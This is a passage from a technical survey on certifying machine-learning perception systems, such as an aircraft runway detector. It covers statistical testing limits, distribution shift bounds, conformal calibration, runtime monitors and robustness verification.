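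*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper adds that a correction can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers must run the corrected program for a long time before they can trust it again.

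For learned models this is a serious objection, because developers usually respond to a failure by retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A developer who retrains after a miss on approach 29,000 therefore has to start counting again from zero.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under one standard way of representing ignorance, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

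*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to expect a median of a billion hours until the next failure.

The target of one failure per billion hours is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing but also acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

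Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing. A simulator might give a runway detector the same advantage. At a tenth of a second each, three billion simulated approaches would take 1,000 computers about three and a half days. The result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces conditions that occur once in a billion approaches, and nobody has enough real flights to check that.

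### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system before testing it, such as engineers' analysis of the design and sometimes years of service from similar products. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with test results, but it normally requires a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can honestly supply.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

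For a test without failures, we can find this worst case directly. Let θ be the prior confidence that the risk is at most ε, and let *b* be the required limit, which is higher than ε. The most pessimistic distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε, the value in the good range that makes a clean test least likely. It puts the rest just above *b*, the value in the bad range that makes a clean test most likely. After *m* tests without a failure, the confidence that the risk is at most *b* is then

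θ(1 − ε)^m / [θ(1 − ε)^m + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^m].

If ε is a tenth of the limit, an assessor who wants 95% confidence needs the following numbers of approaches without a failure:

| Prior confidence | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 32,700 | 3.27 billion |
| 80% | 17,300 | 1.73 billion |
| 90% | 8,300 | 830 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Good prior evidence can therefore make the runway test much shorter, but it does not make the stricter target practical to verify by testing. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system meets that target and sees 30,000 perfect approaches ends with 90.0002%, so almost all the support for the claim comes from the prior.

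Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can justify such a strong prior. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, an observer who started with no knowledge of the method should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. A probability of 95% would require 18 earlier products that closely resembled the new one and demonstrably met the target. No manufacturer has 18 neural networks with a demonstrated failure rate of one in a billion. More than thirty years later, Strigini (2025) still observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind such claims "are so often wrong".

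According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), some conservative methods reach stronger conclusions by allowing for the possibility that a program has no faults. That possibility is credible for a short program that closes a valve but not for a network that interprets images, since Wiesbrock is surely right that such a system will always have shortcomings.

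The 2026 paper also describes a more promising use of prior evidence, in which an operator deploys autonomous vehicles in stages. Each stage is short enough for the existing evidence to support a prediction of safe operation, and its results then justify a longer stage. Short predictions are easier to support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even an observer with no prior opinion who has seen 30,000 perfect approaches would put the chance that the next 1,000 will also be perfect at about 97%. But passengers in the early stages still bear a risk that nobody has shown to meet the final target.

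### Searching for failures in simulation

Most cases in a random test are easy. Importance sampling includes more of the difficult cases and corrects for this by weighting the results, as with rare conditions in a data set. If *p*(x) is the probability of a condition in operation and *q*(x) is its probability in the test, each result gets the weight *p*(x)/*q*(x).

For example, suppose a glare condition occurs on one approach in 10,000, and testers use it for half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each of those 500 runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the detector fails on 100 of them and on none of the others, the estimated risk is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000. Ordinary sampling would probably not have included the condition in 1,000 runs.

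Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use this idea to test Xwing's runway detector, with funding from Xwing. Durand and colleagues make the method the centre of their certification argument and call it a statistical verifier. It treats the detector as a black box and builds a cheap substitute, a Gaussian process, which predicts from the points already tested whether the detector will fail at any other point and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round:

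1. The program picks a point where the prediction is very uncertain, at first favouring conditions that are common in operation.
2. It picks another near the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. It draws a third from the region where it predicts failure, again favouring common conditions.
4. A flight simulator produces an image for each point, the detector processes the images, and the program updates its predictions.

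At the end, the program divides the domain into a grid of 250,000 points. The estimated failure probability is the share of operation that falls on points with a predicted failure:

Σ *p*(x)*g*(x) / Σ *p*(x),

where *g*(x) is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise.

Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers. With 999 runs, its estimates were within 1% of the true probability on all three. On the problem designed to resemble the runway detector, simpler ways of choosing the points gave errors of 26% to 58%.

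The test of the runway detector itself varied only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The detector failed on 571 of the 999 simulated images, whereas ordinary sampling would have found about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 runs.

This is an impressive way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't guarantee performance. The final sum uses the substitute's predictions, and the detector itself was run on less than 1% of the grid points. A small failure region between tested points could go unnoticed, and a region that made up only one 10,000th of operation would use up the entire permitted risk. The calculation for the runway detector also has no confidence interval. The method was accurate on the artificial problems, but this doesn't show that it is accurate on a network whose failures may have a more irregular pattern.

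The estimate is also per image, but the requirement is per approach. A detector that misses the runway in 0.58% of images might lose it on far fewer approaches if the misses are scattered, or on about 0.58% of them if all the misses come from the same few flights.

The estimate also depends on the assumed operating conditions, as Moss and colleagues emphasise. They use standard deviations of 0.5 degrees for the angle and 1 nautical mile for the distance. Durand and colleagues use 0.3 degrees and 1.5 nautical miles, and stop after 33 rounds instead of 333, yet report the same estimate of 0.0058. Thirty-three rounds would give only 99 runs, well short of the number at which the estimate settled in the original experiment. One of the two descriptions is probably inaccurate, and a certifier would need to know which.

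Durand and colleagues suggest that an applicant could meet the limit by activating the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. This is sensible, but an applicant who chooses the restriction after seeing where the detector failed needs a new test inside the smaller domain, precise enough to confirm a risk of one in 10,000.

### Redundancy around the model

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that its software does not need to be ultra-reliable. They cite a British nuclear industry guideline that engineers should never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant that needs more protection must have separate safety mechanisms. The runway detector is similarly backed up by its health monitor, satellite navigation and the instrument landing system.

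Multiplying failure probabilities makes redundancy look very effective. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per execution. If the errors are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system's probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

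Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two neural networks trained on the same images would probably share many difficult cases.

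Testing can expose dependence between failures but can't rule it out when the failures are very rare. If the runway detector misses one runway in 10,000 and the health monitor overlooks one miss in 1,000, the two fail together once in ten million approaches. To confirm the monitor's rate at 95% confidence, developers would need about 3,000 real misses, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Collecting that many would take about 30 million approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly. Developers could provoke misses artificially, for example by covering the camera, but the monitor might catch those more easily than natural ones.

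The case for redundancy is stronger when the components fail for different physical reasons. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, but it does not affect a radio signal from the ground. A certifier can examine this engineering argument about causes, although it doesn't produce a measured probability.

### When test examples are related

The exact bound assumes independent examples, and video frames from one landing are not independent. Durand and colleagues' test set has 3,488 images, which would support a risk of at most 0.09% if they were independent and the detector made no errors. A common approximation for the number of independent examples that carry as much information is

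*n* / [1 + (c − 1)ρ],

where *c* is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With about 388 images on each of nine flights, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,488 images to the equivalent of 88, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 18.

Counting whole approaches, as the runway requirement does, removes this problem, but approaches can still be related if, for example, they all took place during the same storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this situation, using two unknown quantities: the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure follows another failure. If the second probability is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so runs begin a tenth as often as isolated failures would for the same overall probability of failure.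 Developers then need about 300,000 approaches without a miss instead of 30,000.

### When labels are wrong

A model's output is wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. The model's risk is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the rate of label errors. This bound holds even when the model and the annotator make the same mistakes, which is the dangerous case. If an annotator overlooks a runway in fog and the detector does too, the miss counts as a success in the test.

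Rechecking only the disagreements would never uncover that case, so developers must also check a random sample of the agreements. For the runway limit, they could split the permitted risk equally between disagreements and label errors. At 95% confidence overall, they would need about 74,000 approaches without a disagreement and 74,000 checked labels without a mistake. The same approaches could serve for both, provided that the checks are reliable. Because runway locations are fixed, developers could use the aircraft's recorded position to check whether a runway should be in view, instead of asking a second person to look at the same foggy image.

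### When developers reuse a test set

A developer might submit 20 detectors, each with a risk exactly at the limit, to the same 30,000-approach test. Each detector has a 5% chance of passing. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

If developers fix all 20 candidates in advance, the correction is to divide δ by 20, which only doubles the requirement, from 30,000 to 60,000 approaches. The same correction works if they build the candidates one after another, learn only that each has failed, and stop at the first pass. The earlier results then add no information beyond the number of attempts, so there are still only 20 detectors to consider.

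The correction is not enough when developers learn more than whether the detector passed. Durand and colleagues would keep the failed images from the developers but let the certification team describe the failures in general terms. Developers told that the detector fails at dusk can collect more dusk images. This improves the detector but also adapts it to this particular test, which may contain only some of the conditions that cause failures. The old test set can then still guide development, but it can't support the final claim.

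Nessler and colleagues want certification tests to use examples drawn at random after training has ended. They reject fixed test sets because information about them will eventually reach the training process. Mathematically, a test set collected earlier is just as good if it has stayed secret, but drawing the examples after training makes it much easier for an outsider to verify that nothing leaked.

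### When an average hides a weak group

If fog at night occurs on one approach in 1,000, a random test of 30,000 approaches contains only about 30 with such fog. Even if the detector finds the runway every time, the test shows only that it misses fewer than 9.5% of runways in night fog, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 across all approaches.

To correct for this, developers can set a separate requirement for each listed condition and collect extra examples of the rare ones. For all the limits to hold together, they must again divide δ by the number of conditions. With 20 conditions, showing a risk of at most 1% in each takes about 600 perfect approaches per condition, or 12,000 in total. Showing a risk of at most one in 10,000 in each would take 1.2 million in total. Certifiers therefore have to decide how much protection each condition needs, and conditions that nobody listed remain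 unprotected.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of estimating how often a model is wrong, developers can make its output less precise, so that it is right at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, is a general method for this. Applied to the runway detector, it works as follows:

1. Developers set aside *n* approaches that played no part in training, and pick one image at random from each.
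2. For each image, they compute a score, such as the largest distance in pixels between a predicted runway corner and the true one.
3. They sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses.
4. In operation, the system draws a circle of that radius around each predicted corner.

With 999 approaches and α = 1%, the radius of each circle would be the 990th smallest score, for example eight pixels. On a new approach, all four true corners would then lie inside their circles with a probability of at least 99%.

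The proof uses only symmetry. If the new approach comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is at least 99%. This holds however bad the detector is, but a bad detector gets large circles, which in the extreme case cover the whole image and are useless. Developers therefore have to report the size of the circles as well as the guarantee.

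The 99% is an average over both new approaches and random draws of the calibration set, which matters when the limit is strict. For α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs only 9,999 approaches and uses the largest score among them. But there is a 37% chance of drawing a calibration set whose circles miss more often than the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, developers need 29,956 approaches, the same number as for a test without failures.

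### Risk-controlling calibration

Risk-controlling calibration provides this stronger kind of guarantee for any setting that trades one kind of error for another. For example, the runway detector discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7. A lower threshold would mean fewer missed runways but more false alarms.

Developers list the candidate thresholds in advance, from the most cautious to the least, for example 0.1, 0.2 and so on. They calculate the exact upper limit on the rate of missed runways for each threshold in turn, using the same calibration set. They stop when a limit exceeds the permitted rate and install the last threshold that passed. If 0.1 fails, the detector has no acceptable setting.

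With probability at least 1 − δ, the installed threshold meets the requirement. The developers can end with an unsafe threshold only if they accept the first unsafe one on the list, and the exact bound limits the probability of this to at most δ. Because the order is fixed, they do not need to divide δ by the number of thresholds, as they would if they tried every threshold and picked their favourite.

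### Why neither method protects each input

Both methods control an average over operation. Suppose 10% of approaches take place at night. Circles that contain the corners on 99.9% of daytime approaches and 90.9% of night approaches meet a 99% guarantee, but the miss rate is 91 times as high at night as by day.

Developers can calibrate day and night separately, and the guarantee then holds for each. They can't do the same for single images, because a camera never records exactly the same image twice, so no calibration example gives direct evidence about the image the camera is recording now. To draw conclusions about that image, developers have to assume that similar images give similar errors, and the methods avoid such assumptions. Without them, a guarantee for every possible image would generally require circles too large to be useful.

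A guarantee that holds on average may also fail for the subset of outputs that an operator acts on. For example, an autopilot might use the detector's output only when the detector is very confident. If the detector is often overconfident in glare, the accepted outputs could be wrong much more than 1% of the time, even though the guarantee holds on average over all approaches. Developers should therefore calibrate on the outputs that the system will use.

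## Performance when operating conditions differ from the test

A performance test measures a model's risk on the distribution that supplied the test examples. The result applies in service only while that distribution matches the operating distribution. Airlines open new routes, camera lenses get scratched and airports repaint their runways, so the match rarely lasts. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift.

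### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input *x* and its correct output *y* can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). Each standard kind of distribution shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other factor in that product fixed.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Runway example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, p(x) | The correct output for a given input, p(y\|x) | The airline adds winter flights, so more images show snow |
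| Label shift | How often each output is correct, p(y) | The inputs that go with each output, p(x\|y) | Half of the test images contain a runway, but 90% of the images in operation do |
| Concept shift | The correct output for a given input, p(y\|x) | How often each input occurs, p(x) | An airport turns a runway into a taxiway and leaves the old markings, so the same image now calls for "no runway" |

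Developers who know the new frequencies can correct for label shift by weighting the error rates on images with and without a runway, as they do for rare conditions. Priye, Wang and colleagues note in *Available Guardrails* (2026) that some versions of conformal prediction also reweight examples to allow for a known change in the inputs. Weighting can't correct for concept shift. In the taxiway example, the old labels are wrong, so developers need new ones.

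### How far the error can rise

Let P be the distribution behind the test and D the operating distribution. Let A be the set of all pairs (x, y) on which the model is wrong. The model's risk is then P(A) in the test and D(A) in operation. The probabilities that P and D give to any set of pairs differ by at most the total variation distance, TV. So D(A) − P(A) is at most TV, and therefore

R_D ≤ R_P + TV.

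This holds for every model and all three kinds of shift, but even a small shift can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a test has shown that the runway detector misses at most 0.01% of runways. With a distance of only 1%, the limit in operation is 1.01%, about a hundred times higher. The actual miss rate can get that high. If one approach in 100 is through wildfire smoke, which never occurred in the test, and the detector always fails in smoke, it will miss about 1.01% of runways.

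A different measure gives a much better result when familiar conditions merely become more common. If no pair is more than B times as likely in operation as in the test, then adding up the probabilities of the pairs in A gives

R_D ≤ B × R_P.

If no condition is more than twice as frequent in operation as in the test, the error can therefore at most double, from 0.01% to 0.02%. If snow rises from 1% to 2% of approaches, the total variation distance is 1%, so the first bound would allow an error of up to 1.01%. But the density-ratio bound gives no limit for smoke, because smoke was absent from the test, which makes the ratio infinite.

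Developers can combine the two. If the ratio exceeds B only in conditions that make up a share η of operation, the risk is at most B × R_P + η. If B is 2 and there is smoke on one approach in 100,000, the risk is at most 0.021%.

They can also test each listed condition separately. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks in each condition, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A detector that meets the limit in every listed condition will still meet it if the frequencies of those conditions change, as long as the images within each condition stay the same. This is probably the most useful protection available, although it multiplies the number of test approaches needed.

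### Why the test sample is not enough

The test sample comes from P, so it contains no information about D. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) shows this with two constructed cases in which the labelled source data follow exactly the same distribution. The cases differ only slightly, in how often some inputs occur in operation, yet an acceptable setting of the system exists in only one of them. A certifier could not determine from any analysis of the source data which case applies.

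Unlabelled images from operation would help, but they can't reveal concept shift, because images of the converted taxiway look the same as before.

Even a change in the inputs is hard to measure. Two sets of camera images never have an image in common, so comparing them directly gives the maximum distance even if both sets come from the same month of flights. Developers can group the images by weather and time of day and compare the proportion of images in each group. But grouping can hide differences between images in the same group, so this comparison gives only a lower limit on the true distance, and the certifier needs an upper limit.

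### The ImageNet replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed how large an unintended shift can be. They tried to build a second test set from the same distribution as the original. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, with similar upload dates, and gave paid online annotators nearly the same task as before.

Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. These results suggest that the drop was not caused by researchers tuning their models to the old test set for years, because the newest models would then have gained little on the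 new one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the named object. The average for the original set was 0.71. They then built three test sets from the same pool of new photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
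| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet the choice of images alone moved accuracy by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the fall to noise in the selection frequencies, which came from only about ten annotators per image. Most photographs in the new pool were less clear than those in ImageNet, so a pool image selected by seven of ten annotators was more likely to have a true selection frequency below 70% than above it. Matching on the noisy frequencies therefore let in too many unclear images.

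Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 annotators per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had averaged slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for the bias, the researchers were left with 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point fall unexplained.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) note that some photographs show several objects but have only one official label. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball and the official label is "ball", a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong. They found more than one valid label for 48% of the new images but only 16% of the old ones. When any valid label counted as correct, the accuracy gap between the old and new images shrank to less than one percentage point for 78 of 315 models, though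 it reached 11 points for others.

This evidence is weaker because different teams relabelled the two sets using different methods. An earlier study of 1,000 images from each set found that 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the old ones had multiple labels. A set with more accepted labels per image is also easier to score well on.

The later findings make the experiment more relevant to certification. A careful team matched the one statistic it knew to be important, and its figures looked right, but the distributions still differed. Developers could make the same mistake if they use rough estimates of visibility to match a runway test set to operating conditions.

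### Certificates for a stated distance

A distributionally robust certificate gives an upper bound on the model's risk for every distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives one that needs no access to the model's internals and uses only the average and variance of the loss on a test sample.

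They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z)D(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs z = (x, y), or becomes an integral if the inputs are continuous. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For outputs that are right or wrong, the argument has a simple geometrical form:

1. Draw each distribution as an arrow whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. The squares add up to 1, so every arrow has length 1.
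2. The angle θ between the arrows for P and D satisfies cos θ = 1 − H².
3. Separate the coordinates for pairs that the model gets right from those for pairs that it gets wrong. The squares of the second group add up to the risk. If φ is the angle between the arrow for P and the space of error-free directions, the test risk is sin²φ.
4. Turning the arrow by θ can increase that angle by at most θ.

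The risk in operation is therefore at most

sin²(φ + θ),

as long as the two angles together don't exceed 90 degrees. For a detector with a risk of 0.01% in the test, the three measures of shift give these limits:

| Change in operation | Total variation | Density ratio | Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow rises from 1% to 2% of approaches | 1.01% | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Smoke, absent from the test, occurs on 1% | 1.01% | No limit | 1.21% |

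Weber and colleagues calculated certificates at 99% confidence for large image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They describe their ImageNet results as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. To check the limits, they created 100,000 random label shifts of the CIFAR-10 and review data, some with classes the model had never seen. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, with a clear gap. The gap is partly because the shifts were chosen at random and need not include the worst one.

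In another experiment, the digits 0 to 4 were green in training and the digits 5 to 9 were red. The classifier learned to classify by colour, so it failed when the colours were reversed. Weber and colleagues mixed images with original and reversed colours in different proportions and found the certificate quite tight, which follows from the formula. If the classifier makes no errors on the original colours and one image in ten has reversed colours, the limit on its error rate is exactly 10%, which is also the error rate of a classifier that relies entirely on colour.

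These certificates limit the error only if the distance is below a given value, which has to be established separately. This is feasible for label shift, because H depends only on the class frequencies. For covariate shift, Weber and colleagues call estimating H from data largely an open problem.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Other certificates use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They suit gradual changes, such as images that all become a little darker. Weber and colleagues found on small artificial problems that earlier versions became loose as networks grew.

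Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the bound

R_D ≤ R_P + ρL,

where ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance and L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. Software that verifies neural networks can supply a reliable value for the network's part of L. The developer still has to choose ρ or estimate it from operational data.

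However, the proof assumes without justification that the correct output stays fixed as the input changes. A detector that outputs "no runway" for every image never changes its output, so L is 0 and the bound implies that shift can't raise its error. But if the share of images with a runway rises from 1% to 50%, so does its error. The inequality holds when each image changes slightly and keeps its label. For covariate shift in general, it needs another term for how quickly the correct output changes with the input.

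*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk-controlling calibration to a known shift by weighting each calibration example by the density ratio D(x)/P(x). Large ratios require larger samples. For example, if snow rises from 1% to 20% of approaches, a test of 30,000 approaches contains only about 300 with snow. Even if the detector misses none of those runways, its miss rate in snow could still be about 1%, which would add 0.2 percentage points to the overall risk. The guarantee also assumes correct weights, and the paper leaves errors in estimated weights to future work.

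*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises an earlier bound that adds a term for the difference between the correct outputs under P and D. If the test distribution contains no snowy images, it doesn't define a correct output for them, so that term could have any value. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) derives guarantees for certain networks by comparing the samples' moments (averages of powers and products of the inputs) with those of a reference distribution. Its proof requires extreme inputs to be very rare.

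A more practical approach is to design the system to limit the shift. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) studies controllers that learn by copying an expert. A small error can take the vehicle into a state that the expert never visited, where the controller makes a larger error. The paper's training method limits this effect, and a separate conventional controller counteracts disturbances such as wind. Under the paper's assumptions about the vehicle's dynamics, the two together keep the distribution of the vehicle's states within a calculated Wasserstein distance of the intended distribution. An autopilot could use this approach to keep an aircraft near the glide slope, but it could not prevent shifts caused by smoke or the position of the sun.

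The recent methods are therefore most useful when developers have operational data or can control the cause of the shift. With any of these methods, developers still need to know how far operating conditions may differ from test conditions.

### What a runtime monitor can guarantee

A runtime monitor checks inputs during operation. When an input looks unfamiliar, the monitor rejects the model's output and hands over to a fallback, such as the instrument landing system or a pilot. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, presents a certification framework with two parts, safe design and this kind of runtime error detection. Its main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

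Monitors usually score how unfamiliar an image is, for instance by measuring the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and the nearest representation from training. Developers can limit false alarms with the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. They record the highest score in each of 999 fresh approaches under known conditions and set the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest of these scores.

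A new approach from the same distribution then has at most a 1% probability of setting off the alarm, averaged over the draw of the calibration approaches. For a cargo airline with 400 flights a week, this would mean up to about four false alarms a week. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless for detection.

No comparable guarantee exists for detecting unknown conditions. The monitor accepts a large range of images, and developers have seen only some of them. If all the images from a new condition fall within that range, the monitor raises no alarm. To rule this out, the monitor would have to reject every image that differs from those it has already received, which would mean rejecting everything, since a camera never records exactly the same image twice. Concept shift is even harder to catch, because a monitor that checks only images can't distinguish the converted taxiway from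 the runway it used to be.

Developers can measure how well a monitor detects the unfamiliar conditions they think of, but a monitor that catches 99% of images with snow may still miss smoke. Some networks represent unfamiliar inputs internally in nearly the same way as familiar ones, a fault known as feature collapse, and a monitor based on those representations then fails. To test for this fault, Valentin suggests withholding part of the training data and checking whether the network represents it differently from the rest.

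It is also hard to decide whether the monitor should reject new combinations of familiar conditions. If the training data include rainy days and dry nights but no rainy nights, rejecting a rainy night would reduce availability even when the detector works well in it, but accepting it would mean relying on performance that nobody has tested.

The monitor's required detection rate can be very high. If smoke occurs on 1% of approaches and the detector always fails in it, the monitor must catch at least 99% of the smoky approaches to limit undetected misses to at most one in 10,000 approaches. The fallback also has to work in smoke, and the handover has to come early enough for a pilot to abandon the landing. Simple checks are easier to justify when they use measured quantities. For example, a rule that activates the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway doesn't depend on how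 a network represents images.

### Learning from operation

Field data can reveal shifts that a monitor misses if someone labels a random sample of all landing approaches. Developers who examine only the approaches that set off an alarm will never find the errors the model made with high confidence. For runways, the aircraft's recorded position can supply most of the labels with little effort.

Detection still takes time. Suppose a shift raises the miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. At 400 approaches a week, the first miss comes after two and a half weeks on average. One miss in 1,000 approaches is weak evidence of a shift, since it would happen about 10% of the time without one. Two misses in 2,000 approaches would happen less than 2% of the time without a shift, but collecting that evidence takes about five weeks, and the system misses two runways in that time. Smaller shifts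 take longer to detect. If the miss rate rises only to one in 5,000, the first miss comes after twelve and a half weeks on average.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats most of these problems as open research. It notes that traditional learning theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution and breaks down when the distribution changes. Models designed to withstand every possible shift may be so conservative that they perform poorly. The report therefore recommends research into combining robustness with real-time adaptation, although an adapted model would be unverified.

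The report also calls for public data sets that divide a safety-critical task into scenarios and state the harm that could result in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies, rather than for one assumed mixture. The report finds that research, standards and engineering practice offer little guidance on evaluation during operation.

The National Academies note that novelty detection in a monitor works only if the network has learned features that distinguish new objects from known ones, which depends on sufficiently varied training data. They ask whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a data set, and whether analyzing the task could put an upper limit on the distribution shift a system will encounter. Without such a limit, a certifier can't turn any of the bounds under shift into an unconditional error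 rate.

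## Guarantees of robustness to changed inputs

Robustness guarantees cover a change to a single input, such as an image that someone has tampered with or that a dusty lens has darkened. They don't cover a shift in the whole distribution or changes to the training data.

### Stability and correctness

The weaker and stronger versions of local robustness can be written as formulas, where *y* is the correct output for *x* and *d* measures distance:

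- Stability: h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.
- Correctness: h(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

A detector that always reports "no runway" is stable even when it is wrong. If the output is correct for *x*, stability makes it correct for every nearby x′, as long as the right answer is the same for all of them. For a numerical output such as a steering angle, stability means that |h(x′) − h(x)| stays below a tolerance.

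*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is a small distance from the original input but breaks stability. In a well-known case, noise too faint to see made a network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

The distance *d* has several common definitions. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by one grey level, or 1/255, gives an L∞ distance of 0.004 and an L2 distance of 1.52.

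### Worst case, average case and population

| Kind of robustness | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Worst case | For this image, does any change within the permitted distance alter the output? |
| Average case | For this image, how likely is a random change of the permitted size to alter the output? |
| Population level | In what share of operational images can a permitted change cause an error? |

Worst-case and average-case robustness can differ greatly. Suppose a detector adds up all 150,528 input values using positive and negative weights of equal size. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by one grey level and lowers every other value by one shifts the total by 150,528 units. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by √150,528, or about 388 units. The detector could therefore withstand a lot of random noise but fail under a deliberate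 change too small to see.

The population-level quantity is

P(some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

It combines the two kinds of reasoning, because it looks for the worst change to each image but takes the probability over images.

### Exact verification

Many networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once we know which ReLUs are active, meaning that their inputs are positive, the network reduces to a linear function.

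To verify such a network exactly, a program writes each layer as equations and the permitted changes as inequalities. It then adds the condition for failure, such as "the score for 'no runway' is at least as high as the score for 'runway'". A constraint solver looks for an input that satisfies all of these constraints. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust to the permitted changes.

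The difficulty is that every ReLU has two states. A network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them:

1. The program computes a cheap lower limit on the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the others.
2. If the limit is positive, the whole region is safe.
3. Otherwise, the program searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.
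4. If it finds none, it splits the region by fixing the state of one ReLU or halving the range of one input, and starts again on each part.

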